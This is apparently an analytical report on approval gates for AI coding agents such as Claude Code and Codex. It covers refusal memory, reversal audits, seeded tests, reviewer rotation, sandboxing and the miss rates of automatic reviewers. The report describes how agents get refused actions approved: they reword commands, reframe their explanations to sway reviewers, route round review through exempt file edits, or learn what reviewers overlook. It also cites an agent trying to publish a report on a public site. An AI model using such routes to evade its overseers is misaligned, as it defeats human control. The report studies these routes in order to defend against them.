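Some refusals result from how a command is written rather than what it would do. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocks a forced deletion when the command hides the target behind a variable whose value the reviewer can't see. If the agent repeats the command with the folder's name written out, that reason for blocking it no longer applies, even though the command may delete the same files. A memory of refused effects would have to distinguish deletions that were prohibited from deletions whose target was unclear.

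The benefit may be large when a program can recognise the refused effect. In tests, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Denial to Detour* that remembering refused effects stopped agents from completing them later and barely reduced legitimate recovery from technical faults. However, the researchers had told the test software which actions shared an effect, so the result shows what good matching could achieve but not how to build it.

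Claude Code already has a partial memory of this kind. If a user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent must not upload its changes, the automatic reviewer blocks matching actions until the user lifts the ban. The agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. A language model does the matching, so it can go by meaning instead of exact words. But the ban exists only in the conversation, and the reviewer can lose it when the program shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule, which lasts but matches commands by their wording rather than their meaning.

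A product can also ask users how far a refusal extends. The first time an agent under automatic review tries to read a file outside the project folder, Claude Code offers two ways to refuse. One blocks that read and asks again next time, and the other blocks all such reads from then on. This resembles the choice that Salerno and colleagues proposed. It works here because a program can easily check whether a file is outside the project folder, but would have trouble checking whether a request falls under "anything that requires my password."

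The wording of a refusal can reduce repeated requests, even if the system doesn't match new requests against refused ones. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* warns that a bare "denied" encourages agents to retry or try workarounds. It suggests a message that says who or what refused the action, states that the action did not run and, for firm rules, forbids workarounds. The paper adds that this wording can't prevent an agent from trying the action in another form, and it leaves open how often models do so.

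Explanations seem to help honest agents. In the experiment by Sankar and colleagues, giving a reason reduced repeated calls, and agents completed 70.9% of tasks, up from 68.9%, though a difference that small could be due to chance. With fewer confused retries, a limit would also stop fewer honest agents.

### What the limits cost

A simple count treats revisions and repeats the same. An agent that proposes three successively safer versions of an action, each still slightly too risky, reaches the limit as fast as one that sends the same command three times. OpenAI and Anthropic reduce this problem by letting the agent continue after the first refusal. Anthropic explains that a mistaken refusal then usually leads to only one retry, whereas ending the session after every refusal would make long tasks impractical even at an error rate of 0.4%.

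When a run stops, the delay depends on whether anyone is there. A user at the keyboard can correct the agent in seconds, but one who left it running overnight may find in the morning that it stopped before midnight. An attacker could cause such a stop by planting instructions that lead to a series of refusals. That would be a nuisance, but much less harmful than the action the instructions asked for.

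The more serious risk is that annoyed users may switch the gate off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. Gusto adopted automatic review because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same reaction among Codex users. But all of this evidence concerns frequent prompts. A limit that few sessions reach should annoy users much less, although one that regularly ended long jobs might not.

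### Limits on the total number of requests

A denial limit doesn't cap the total number of requests, because approved requests don't count toward it. Protecting a tired reviewer would require a cap on all the requests that reach them, whether approved or denied. The documented limits in Claude Code and Codex don't include one.

For login prompts, one cap can serve both purposes, because an account owner should refuse every prompt they didn't cause. About 1% of Microsoft's users accepted the first prompt when it didn't require number matching. If every later prompt had the same chance of being accepted, an attacker who sent 100 would succeed 63% of the time, and a cap of five would reduce that to 5%. The real chance probably changes from prompt to prompt, but a cap has little downside, since few people need to log in dozens of times in an hour.

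An agent may have good reason to send dozens of requests in an hour, so a cap needs a rule for requests over the limit. Refusing them stalls the work, and letting them through unchecked gives a harmful agent an incentive to use up the allowance before sending a harmful request. Holding them until the reviewer has had a break is safer, but the agent has to wait.

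## Can audits of reversed refusals find what slipped through?

A reversal audit can catch many of the dangerous actions that an agent gets approved on a second or later attempt, and it takes little work because few requests need checking. It can't catch those approved on the first attempt, which make up the great majority of dangerous approvals when reviewers are as lenient as the testers in Anthropic's experiment. Random audits and seeded tests have to cover those. No published study appears to have tested a reversal audit at an approval gate, so the case for it rests on arithmetic and on institutions that have tried parts of the idea.

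### How a reversal audit works

1. A program links each new request to earlier refusals that involved the same target, such as a file, server, account or recipient.
2. If a reviewer approves the new request, the program sends both versions to an auditor who took no part in either decision. The auditor sees the commands, the contents of any files or scripts, and the reason for the first refusal.
3. The program hides the second reviewer's verdict, and the auditor decides whether the later request should go ahead.
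4. The auditor records whether the agent changed the action or only its description and, if it changed the action, whether the change met the objection.

An audit can link requests much more loosely than a denial limit can, because a wrong match takes only a few minutes of the auditor's time instead of blocking honest work. The program can therefore include doubtful matches and let the auditor discard the unrelated pairs.

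Hiding the second reviewer's verdict keeps it from swaying the auditor, but an auditor who receives only approved requests can work it out. Mixing in some resubmissions that the second reviewer refused would prevent this.

The audit also needs a reason for the first refusal, which users seldom give. A gate could offer a short list of reasons whenever someone refuses.

A user working alone has no colleague to audit reversed refusals and probably gave both the refusal and the later approval. Another AI model could do the audit, preferably a different one from any automatic reviewer that approved the request, since the same model may repeat its mistake.

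### An invented week

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 requests in a week. Reviewers refuse 30 of them, the same share as in Claude Code, and later approve new versions of 12 of them. The auditor might find the following.

| Finding | Requests | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed the action and met the objection | 8 | Nothing |
| The agent changed the action, but the objection still applies | 1 | Stops or reverses the action if it can |
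| The agent changed only the description, and the new facts show that the first refusal was a mistake | 1 | Corrects the reviewer's information |
| The agent changed only the description, and the objection still applies | 2 | Stops or reverses the action if it can |

One of the last two might be the invoice file `report.csv`, if one of the user's colleagues approved it after reading a new explanation. The auditor sees both versions side by side and can tell that the contents are identical.

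Auditing all 12 reversals adds 1.2% to the review load if an audit takes as long as an ordinary review. Comparing two versions might take five times as long, which would add 6%. A random check of 12 of the 1,000 requests would have a 1.2% chance of including any particular one of the three bad reversals, and would miss all three in about 96% of weeks.

Auditing reversed refusals reduces audit work only if bad approvals are more common among them than among other approvals. That is plausible, since someone has already objected to each request, and at the European bank described earlier, loans that took more than two attempts defaulted more often.

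If an action can't be undone, an audit afterward can only inform the next decision. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automatic reviewer refused, and Claude Code asked the user what to do. If the user had approved publication, an audit the next morning might have led the company to take the report down and ban such uploads, but the company couldn't have recalled any copies already made.

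A company could therefore hold irreversible actions until the auditor answers, and audit the rest later. With 12 reversals a week, few actions would have to wait.

### Making applicants disclose earlier refusals

A gate can also show the earlier refusal to the second reviewer before they decide, which might prevent a bad reversal. Some US courts already work this way.

Investigators must apply to a judge to tap a phone. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, they must describe under oath every earlier application they know of that involved any of the same people, facilities or places, and how the judge ruled on it. The duty depends on the target, so rewording the application doesn't avoid it.

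The duty to disclose earlier applications covers only those the applicants know about, and it relies on their honesty. In *United States v. Sullivan* (1984), a prosecutor asked several times about earlier applications but still failed to disclose one. The government argued that this broke no rule because the prosecutor hadn't known about it. In *United States v. Bellosi* (1974), the government admitted that it had deliberately left out an earlier application against one of its targets. According to the D.C. Circuit appeals court, the government argued that Congress wanted only to stop officials from shopping among judges.

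An approval gate can avoid both problems because every request passes through the same program, which can attach any earlier refusal without relying on the agent's memory or honesty. This also helps when several agents share a task and one doesn't know that a reviewer has already refused another's request.

The foreign intelligence court, which authorises secret surveillance of foreign powers and their agents, has a stricter rule. Under the U.S. Code, none of its judges may hear an application that another has denied, except when the full court sits. The judge who denies an application must immediately record the reasons, and the government can appeal the denial to a court of review.

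That bar applies only to "the same application", and the provision doesn't define how much the government must change for an application to count as new. The U.S. Code partly fills this gap by separately requiring applicants to list earlier applications involving the same people, facilities or places, so a judge who receives a reworded application should learn about the original.

An approval gate could copy this by sending a repeated request only to the person who refused it or to a named senior colleague. An agent then couldn't benefit when a more lenient reviewer took over the next shift. But the original reviewer might still give in, and work would stop whenever neither person was available.

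US regulators considered a similar duty for medical research and dropped it. Ethics boards (institutional review boards) have to approve most experiments on people. In 1998 a government inspector general reported hearing of a few sponsors or researchers who disliked one board's review and switched to another without telling the new board. The concern was that the second board might not know about the first one's doubts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then asked for comments on a disclosure rule in *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), stressing that the inspector general did not object to seeking a second opinion.

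The FDA also saw a risk that disclosure could lead a board to follow a respected board's earlier decision even if that decision was badly founded. An auditor who sees the reason for a refusal could be swayed in the same way. To guard against this, the auditor could judge the later request on its own and write down an answer before opening the earlier refusal.

The FDA withdrew the proposal in 2006. Many of the 55 comments raised concerns about extra work and delay, and most reported little or no first-hand knowledge of board shopping. That lack of knowledge is weak evidence that shopping was rare, because a board can't easily know about a refusal that an applicant has hidden from it. Supporters of the rule made a similar point, including a hospital official quoted in *Under scrutiny*, who wrote that boards and investigators without this information "are operating in a vacuum".

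A later undercover test showed how much an applicant could gain by trying several boards. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, invented a medical device and sent a study plan for it to three boards. One board unanimously approved the study and described the plan in its minutes as "probably very safe". Another unanimously rejected it, and one of its members called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". An employee of the third called it "junk".

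The board that approved the study accepted a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device and didn't check the FDA's public database. GAO picked boards that asked for little initial paperwork, so the test doesn't show how often boards in general make such mistakes, but it does show that a company whose plan two boards find unacceptable may still get approval from a third.

### Dangerous requests approved the first time

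A reversal audit can examine only requests that someone refused at least once. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, reviewers approve about 86 of every 100 dangerous requests on the first attempt. The table assumes that an agent makes up to three attempts at each dangerous action and that the reviewer judges each attempt independently.

| Outcome for 100 dangerous actions | Reviewer like the testers | Automatic reviewer with an 89% catch rate |
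|---|---|---|
| Approved on the first attempt | 86.4 | 11.0 |
| Approved on the second or third attempt | 13.3 | 18.5 |
| Never approved | 0.3 | 70.5 |
| Share of approved actions that follow a refusal | 13% | 63% |

Even a perfect reversal audit would find only 13% of the dangerous actions that the weaker reviewer approved, compared with 63% for the stronger one. Reversal audits are therefore most useful when the reviewer is already good. They also miss an agent that responds to a refusal by acting without permission.

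Random audits can find dangerous requests that were approved the first time, but they need many checks. Suppose 1 request in 100 is dangerous and reviewers catch 13.6% of these. In a week with 1,000 requests, they would approve eight or nine dangerous ones, and an auditor who checked 100 approvals at random would find slightly fewer than one on average. If only 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, checking 100 approvals a week would find one about every three months.

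A random audit that finds nothing is also weak reassurance. If 1% of approvals were bad, an auditor who checked 300 would still have about a 5% chance of finding none of the bad ones. Checking more of the approvals that involve deleting data, sending it elsewhere or changing permissions should find more problems for the same effort, though it would miss dangers that look routine.

### How many seeded tests does it take?

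Seeded tests solve the problem of rarity by supplying the dangerous requests. To measure a catch rate *c* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, the number of tests needed is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*²

For a catch rate near 80% and a margin of error of five percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16/0.0025, or about 246 tests. A margin of ten points needs 62.

If the company in the example replaced 1 request in 100 with a test, it would need about 25 weeks to run 246 tests. A reviewer who handled 100 requests a week would need almost five years to receive that many. Seeded tests can therefore measure a team's performance, but they can give only a rough idea of one person's. Finding out whether catch rates fall during a session takes even more tests, because the company needs enough both early and late in the session.

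The formula also assumes the tests are independent. Ten tests on one person reveal less about a team than one test on each of ten people.

Anthropic's experiment was a seeded test with 1,053 testers, which gives a margin of error of about two percentage points either side of 13.6%. A company could safely run similar tests on people's own projects by changing only the text on the screen. If the reviewer approves, only the harmless command behind the text runs. If the reviewer refuses, the program should explain that this was a test and show the real command, so that the agent doesn't receive a refusal nobody intended.

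Automatic reviewers are easier to test because they can judge thousands of recorded requests without interrupting anyone. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones got past its automatic reviewer. Anthropic used these results to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

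### Fake threats in airport baggage

Many airports have used seeded tests for years. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and the software records whether the screener reports it. Screeners almost never see a real bomb, so these pictures give them practice and feedback they would not otherwise get. At many airports, screeners who miss too many of the pictures have to retrain.

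The scores probably make screeners look better than they are. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied an airport where screeners caught 88% of the inserted threats. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images, and by their ratings 34% were unrealistic. Some objects seemed to pass through other items in the bag. Others lay where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Unrealistic images were much more common when threats were added to loose items in a tray (65%) than when they were added to bags (8%).

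Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on inserted threats also tend to do well on a separate certification test.

Seeded requests for an agent could have the same weakness. A command to wipe the whole disk during a task about a website's colours is like the gun on the purse. A better test would use the project's own file names and look like a plausible next step.

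Tests are also hard to keep secret. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) describes covert tests in which people try to carry forbidden items through US checkpoints. Screeners at 40 airports did worse when an outside contractor ran these tests than they had when local staff ran them. Officials believed that some airports had failed to keep their tests secret, and a smaller airport had trouble finding testers whom its screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after headquarters discussed the results with local managers. Someone outside the team in charge of a company's approval gate should likewise run at least some of the seeded tests.

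GAO also found gaps in the results from inserted images. In 2013, nearly 14% of US airports reported no results. Some had switched the tests off because the software didn't work with their new X-ray machines.

A test can also set off a real emergency response. In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's airport spotted a suspicious device in an X-ray image. The software normally flashes "This is a test" after a short delay, but this time it didn't (Schneier, 2006, *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*). Staff searched the bags for an object that didn't exist, and the authorities evacuated the airport for two hours. Delta Air Lines put its own costs at more than $1.3 million, according to AviationPros' *Delta*.

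A reviewer who thinks an agent is stealing passwords might similarly shut down a company's systems. The program should therefore tell the reviewer that a request was a test as soon as they answer it, and the security team should have a separate list of tests in case that message fails. Reviewers might also mistake a real attack for a test. They would probably still refuse the request, because approving a test counts against them, but they might not report it.

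Finding a weakness doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. In 2015, the Transportation Security Administration set up a process for fixing weaknesses found in covert airport tests. According to Defense Daily, GAO found that inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses to this process, but none had been formally resolved by September 2018.

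## Does rotating reviewers help?

Rotation may reduce tiredness and habit, but each new reviewer who doesn't know about the earlier refusal gives a persistent agent another chance. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous request, an agent that tries three reviewers who don't share records gets approval 49% of the time. The people who propose rotation for AI agents have not tested it, so the evidence comes mainly from airport screeners, auditors and experiments on bribery.

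"Rotation" can mean three different things:

- Breaks within a shift. The reviewer rests, which counters tiredness.
- Moves between tasks. The reviewer alternates approvals with other work, which counters monotony and, if the work is hands-on, loss of skill.
- Changes of reviewer. Someone else takes over an agent's requests, which counters the habits and trust that build up over a long relationship.

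### Breaks and shift length

EU rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they must take a ten-minute break or move to another job at the checkpoint. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) report in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that the limit probably came from laboratory studies of vigilance decline, not from research on baggage.

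Screeners at real airports seem to maintain their performance better than those laboratory studies suggest. Buser and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Meuter and Lacherez that used an airport's records of fake threats inserted into X-ray images to track detection over sessions of up to 30 minutes. When screeners handled 5.4 images a minute or fewer, the share of threats they caught stayed stable. At a faster pace, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so the share they missed roughly doubled.

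Buser and colleagues then tested longer sessions at another airport for four months. They compared 22 screeners who could work for up to an hour with 19 who kept to about 20 minutes. Both groups caught about 86% of the inserted threats. In the longer sessions, the catch rate fell over time only when images came quickly, as about 15% of them did.

The screeners with longer sessions could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes. So the study shows that people who choose when to rest can do well without a 20-minute limit, but not that everyone can work for an hour. The screeners also worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint.

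Over longer periods, people may report threats less readily. In *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, Ghylin, Drury and colleagues had certified screeners work for four hours or 1,000 images. Both correct detections and false alarms fell between the first hour and the fourth, while the screeners' ability to tell threats from harmless items stayed the same. Rest may not reverse this. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes a one-hour laboratory test in which a ten-minute break every 20 minutes did not affect performance, though screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress.

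These results suggest that an approval gate should limit the pace of requests as well as the length of a session. But breaks can at best return reviewers to their starting level. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, so even perfectly timed breaks would have left them missing about five out of six.

Choosing good reviewers may matter more than scheduling them well. In the field study, differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in catch rates as session length, workload, date and time of day combined.

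### Moving people between tasks

Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving overseers between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. Only the second maintains the skill needed to judge the agent's work. The airport studies can't show whether switching tasks works as well as resting, because screeners in both groups of the field study either switched tasks or rested after each session.

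Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers a break, a rotation or retraining when they miss one. A single miss is a poor trigger, since a screener who catches 86% of threats still misses one in seven. Buser estimates that measuring a screener's performance with even minimal reliability takes about 100 inserted threats. Few reviewers of agents would receive that many planted errors, so a fixed schedule would be more practical.

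### Changing who reviews an agent

Reviewers of AI-written code on GitHub approved more changes as they gained experience. Yu and colleagues therefore suggest that teams limit the share of these reviews that any one person does.

Their data suggest that swapping reviewers between agents may not be enough. Among people who had reviewed code from at least two agents, approval rates rose by similar amounts for Copilot (9.8 percentage points), Codex (9.4) and Devin (8.7). If people become more lenient towards agents in general, a reviewer who moves from Copilot to Devin will be more lenient with Devin too. A team would then need reviewers who had spent time away from agents altogether. However, the comparison is small, and approval of a fourth agent, Cursor, fell by about ten points, based on very little data.

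Long relationships have a clearer effect when the two sides can trade favours. In 1998 the German government ordered regular staff rotation in offices at risk of corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999, published in a journal in 2004) tested the idea in an experiment. Students played firms and officials for 30 rounds, though the instructions never mentioned bribery. In each round, a firm could send an official up to nine talers, the experiment's currency, and the official received three times that amount. The official could then choose an option that earned the firm 20 more talers, cost the official six, and took three from each of the 16 other participants. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing.

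| | Same pairs throughout | New random pairs each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds in which the official made the harmful choice | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Firms offered less when they could not reward the same official later, and officials returned fewer favours even when they received a bribe. The figures for fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment with the same rules, so the comparison is slightly weaker than if Abbink had run both versions together.

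Later experiments mostly agree, though they differ on whether bribers or officials change their behaviour. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation did not reduce the share of firms offering bribes, but that officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned fewer favours to strangers.

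Agents can rarely offer bribes, so these results apply only loosely to approval gates. The closest parallel is an agent that learns what a particular reviewer lets through. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could choose its plans, explanations and timing accordingly. Rotating reviewers frequently would make such knowledge less useful, but this risk is still hypothetical.

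Rotating reviewers can have drawbacks, as company auditing shows. US law requires the partner who leads a company's audit to hand over at least every five years, but the company can keep the same audit firm. Lennox, in *Auditor tenure and rotation*, quotes a 2003 government study which concluded that compulsory rotation of firms "may not be the most efficient way" to improve audits. The study cited the cost of changing firms and the loss of the previous auditor's knowledge. US regulators raised the idea again in 2011. Businesses opposed it so strongly that the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid it, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2018).

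The EU made many companies change audit firms. A study of the reform on the website of ECMI, a capital markets research institute, found that auditors became more independent. Members of company audit committees and, to a lesser extent, auditors said quality had improved, but these are opinions, not counts of errors found. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, concludes that a new firm takes a fresh look at the most important parts of the accounts, while a new partner within the same firm may have less influence. The wider evidence is still inconclusive, even though Florio, in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, counted 128 empirical studies.

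A new partner can use the firm's files, whereas a new firm has to rebuild much of the knowledge in them. A team reviewing an agent can likewise replace the reviewer and keep the records. But the records won't cover everything a regular reviewer knows, such as which database is a disposable copy. A newcomer who doesn't know this may refuse harmless requests or believe an agent that calls the real database a copy.

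### Auditing long runs of approvals

Yu and colleagues also propose "streak audits", in which a second person checks the work of anyone who has approved many changes in a row. Unlike reversal audits, these could find dangerous requests that a reviewer approved the first time.

Auditing long runs of approvals works better for code review than for permission prompts. Even in their latest reviews, the GitHub reviewers approved only 42.4% of the time. If each decision were independent, any given ten in a row would all be approvals about once in 5,300 times, so such a run would be unusual. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, and at that rate 22% of all stretches of 50 would contain only approvals. A perfect reviewer who faced 1 dangerous request in 100 would approve everything in 61% of such stretches. A long run of approved prompts is therefore very weak evidence of carelessness.

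A reviewer could also avoid the audit by occasionally refusing something harmless. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may work to whatever measure their employer uses, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. After a long run of approvals, the program could instead insert a seeded test, which would show whether the reviewer was still reading.

The wording of review comments is not much help in finding careless reviewers. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) analysed 10,104 comments from the same group of GitHub reviewers. Four standard measures, including variety of vocabulary and technical detail, showed no steady decline with experience. A model that compared the comments' meaning could tell with 66% accuracy whether a set of five came from the earlier or later half of a reviewer's comments, but always guessing "later" would have scored 55%.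 Later comments are also not necessarily less careful. Approval rates tended to change before technical detail did, so the comments would probably give a warning too late. Permission prompts usually produce no comments.

### A fresh reviewer or one who remembers?

A new reviewer is less used to the agent, but also doesn't know what a colleague has refused. Suppose that 20% of reviewers would approve a particular dangerous request, and that each would give the same answer every time. An agent that always faces the same person then has a 20% chance of approval, however often it asks. If a new person judges each attempt without any record of earlier attempts, the chance of at least one approval in three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

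Rotation could still be worthwhile if it made reviewers much more careful. In this example, three fresh reviewers without records would be safer only if habituation led the regular reviewer to approve more than 49% of such requests. If an agent asks only once, any reduction in errors helps.

The table compares several ways of handling resubmissions, on the assumption that each reviewer has a 20% chance of approving a dangerous request on a first look.

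| Who decides | Approved on the first attempt | Approved within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The same reviewer, who stands by a refusal | 20% | 20% |
| A new reviewer each time, with no records | 20% | 49% |
| A new reviewer who sees the refusal, which halves the chance of approval | 20% | 35% |
| One reviewer at first, then two independent reviewers after a refusal | 20% | 26% |
| Two new independent reviewers for every attempt | 4% | 12% |

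Returning a resubmitted request to its first reviewer works well only if that person is available and doesn't approve it just to stop the requests. Overworked patent examiners seem to give in this way. If the first reviewer refuses a request by mistake, an honest agent also can't ask another reviewer to reconsider it.

Showing a new reviewer the refusal combines a fresh look with a record of what happened. The halving in the table is only a guess, because the effect depends on what the record contains. A record that says only "refused" may lead the new reviewer to repeat a colleague's mistake. If it includes only the agent's account, the reviewer may believe a false claim that the problem is fixed. The new reviewer needs to see the refused action and the reason for the refusal.

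Requiring two approvals gives the lowest figures in the table, but it doubles the review work for every request that the first reviewer approves. It also blocks more harmless requests. If each reviewer mistakenly refuses 5% of them, two independent reviewers together block almost 10%. Asking for a second approval only after a refusal adds far less work, but it doesn't catch dangerous requests that are approved the first time.

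Requiring two approvals also can't make up for very weak reviewers. If two people each missed 86.4% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes were independent, both would still approve 75% of those commands. In practice, their mistakes would probably overlap, because both would read the same command and the same misleading description.

The two reviewers may also rely on each other, each approving doubtful requests because the other checks them too. If sharing responsibility raised each person's error rate from 20% to more than 45%, two reviewers would approve more dangerous requests than one working alone. In Skitka's flight simulations, adding a partner did not significantly reduce errors. Hiding the first verdict would keep the second reviewer from copying it, but both would still know that someone else was checking.

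Reviewers could even cooperate with an attacker deliberately, for example in return for payment. Some attackers have paid employees to approve logins. Shen, Betz and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in a bribery game (*Improving Truthful Reporting of Polluting Firms by Rotating Inspectors*, 2020). A firm reported its pollution, a verifier checked the report, and an official could check it again. Changing all the partnerships made firms and verifiers significantly more honest, but rotating only some of the players did not. A company worried about collusion should therefore avoid fixed pairs of approvers and change both people, not just one.

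## Is it better to ask people less often, or to let another model decide?

There is better evidence for letting another model decide than for asking people less often. Automatic reviewers missed between 1% and 70% of dangerous actions, depending on the test, but they did far better than people in the one direct comparison, Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. Asking less often saves interruptions, but in an experiment with 113 people, those who answered fewer prompts were no better at stopping an assistant from overreaching, and those who had set their own rules were worse. What the reviewer sees may matter more than how often it decides. An automatic reviewer that saw what a command did in a safe copy of the project prevented much more harm than one that read only the command.

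### Confining the agent

A sandbox removes the need for approval by limiting what an action can affect. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands there, but it has no network access. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex enforces the user's limits on files and network access on macOS, Linux and Windows. The agent has to request permission for anything beyond those limits.

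In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, the sandbox left 720 for the automatic reviewer, which refused seven. Codex stopped to ask the user after three of those refusals, so the user was interrupted three times instead of a possible 720. Trębacz and colleagues note that these ratios depend on the work and the sandbox settings.

Confinement works however persuasive or persistent the agent is. An agent without network access can't send `report.csv` to anyone and can only ask for the network to be opened.

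A sandbox can also make the remaining requests more worth reading, because a larger share of them may be dangerous. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 actions are dangerous and all 10 require access outside the sandbox. The reviewer then sees 1 dangerous request in 72 instead of 1 in 1,000.

Sandboxing lets harmful actions inside the sandbox run without review. An agent allowed to edit the project folder can also ruin the files in it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several approval systems on coding tasks with hidden dangers in *Shall We Approve?*. They left out Codex because most of the harm would have happened inside its default sandbox and never reached its reviewer.

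Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic points out that each new capability needs configuring and that any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Users who tire of this tend to let too much run outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users let every command beginning with `python` run outside it. One had pre-approved a command that starts another Codex agent with no restrictions.

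OpenAI advises users who get too many approval requests to adjust the boundary instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more. They can add the specific folders they use, or allow a precise command such as `cargo test`. Claude Code offers a narrower exception for network access. The agent lists the sites a command needs, the automatic reviewer judges the list together with the command, and an approval opens those sites for that command only.

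Willison would rather limit what an agent can access than improve review, because some attacks look like routine work. In his example, the instructions for a software package include downloading model files before running the tests, but the download tool is malicious and steals data. He doubts that any automatic reviewer could recognise this, but the tool couldn't steal valuable data if the agent had no access to it.

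### What the automatic reviewers see

The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex work from different evidence.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's commands | Yes, except simple lookups | Yes, those relevant to the request |
| The agent's visible explanations | No | Yes |
| Results, such as file contents and web pages | No | Yes, those relevant to the request |
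| The agent's private reasoning | No | No |

The Claude Code column is based on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, which describes the reviews that Claude Code requests itself. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review the actions instead. The reviewer also reads the project's standing instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, it also reads a report on whether there are any.

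This difference matters most for reframing. If an agent resubmits the same command with a new explanation, Codex's reviewer may see that explanation, but Claude Code's won't. In the invoice example, Codex's reviewer could read the agent's claim that the auditor needs the individual rows, but it might also see output showing that `report.csv` contains the suppliers' raw data. Claude Code's reviewer would have to infer the file's contents from the commands that created it.

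Hiding results also protects the reviewer from planted instructions, which usually arrive in a file or web page. But the reviewer then can't check where the agent got its information. If an agent tries to cancel a job called "abc123", Claude Code's reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

Anthropic also found that the reviewer became worse at catching overeager actions when it saw the agent's messages and the results. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less chance to sway the reviewer through framing. A reviewer that saw only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had clearly requested.

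An agent can still influence a reviewer that doesn't read its explanations, since it chooses the file names and writes the comments in its scripts. Delegation creates another opening, because one agent's instructions to another take the place of the user's message, so whatever the first agent asks for looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has the reviewer check the instructions before the second agent starts.

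Claude Code's design should resist reframing better, but neither company's published tests measure how often a refused action is approved after the agent gives a new explanation.

### How many dangerous actions they miss

The miss rates below come from the two companies and from an independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Missed |
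|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Apollo Research's artificial attacks | 7% |
| Claude Code, tested by Ji and colleagues | 91 unsafe actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 70.3% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Artificial overeager actions | 9.7% |
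| Codex, April 2026 | The main kinds of artificial prompt injection | 0.7% |

The 17% represents 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It also reflects a choice to block fewer harmless actions. Claude Code's reviewer starts with a quick filter, which missed only 6.6% of the same actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second check reconsiders everything the filter blocked, which reduced needless refusals to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through.

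In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, asking the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. By November, Anthropic's manual required users to name both the action and what made it dangerous, such as the branch the agent would overwrite, so telling the agent "you can force-push" was no longer enough.

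Ji and colleagues tested this weakness. They wrote 128 requests for tasks such as cancelling old jobs or deleting stale files, and placed things the user had authorised beside similar ones that belonged to someone else. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Claude Code let through 115 of the unsafe actions (81.0%).

Claude Code never sent 51 of the 115 to its reviewer. It exempts most edits to files in the project folder, on the grounds that users can inspect and reverse them later, and such edits made up 36.8% of all actions. When the usual command for a task was missing, the agent often edited a file listing the jobs or stored items instead. The reviewer allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it checked and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones.

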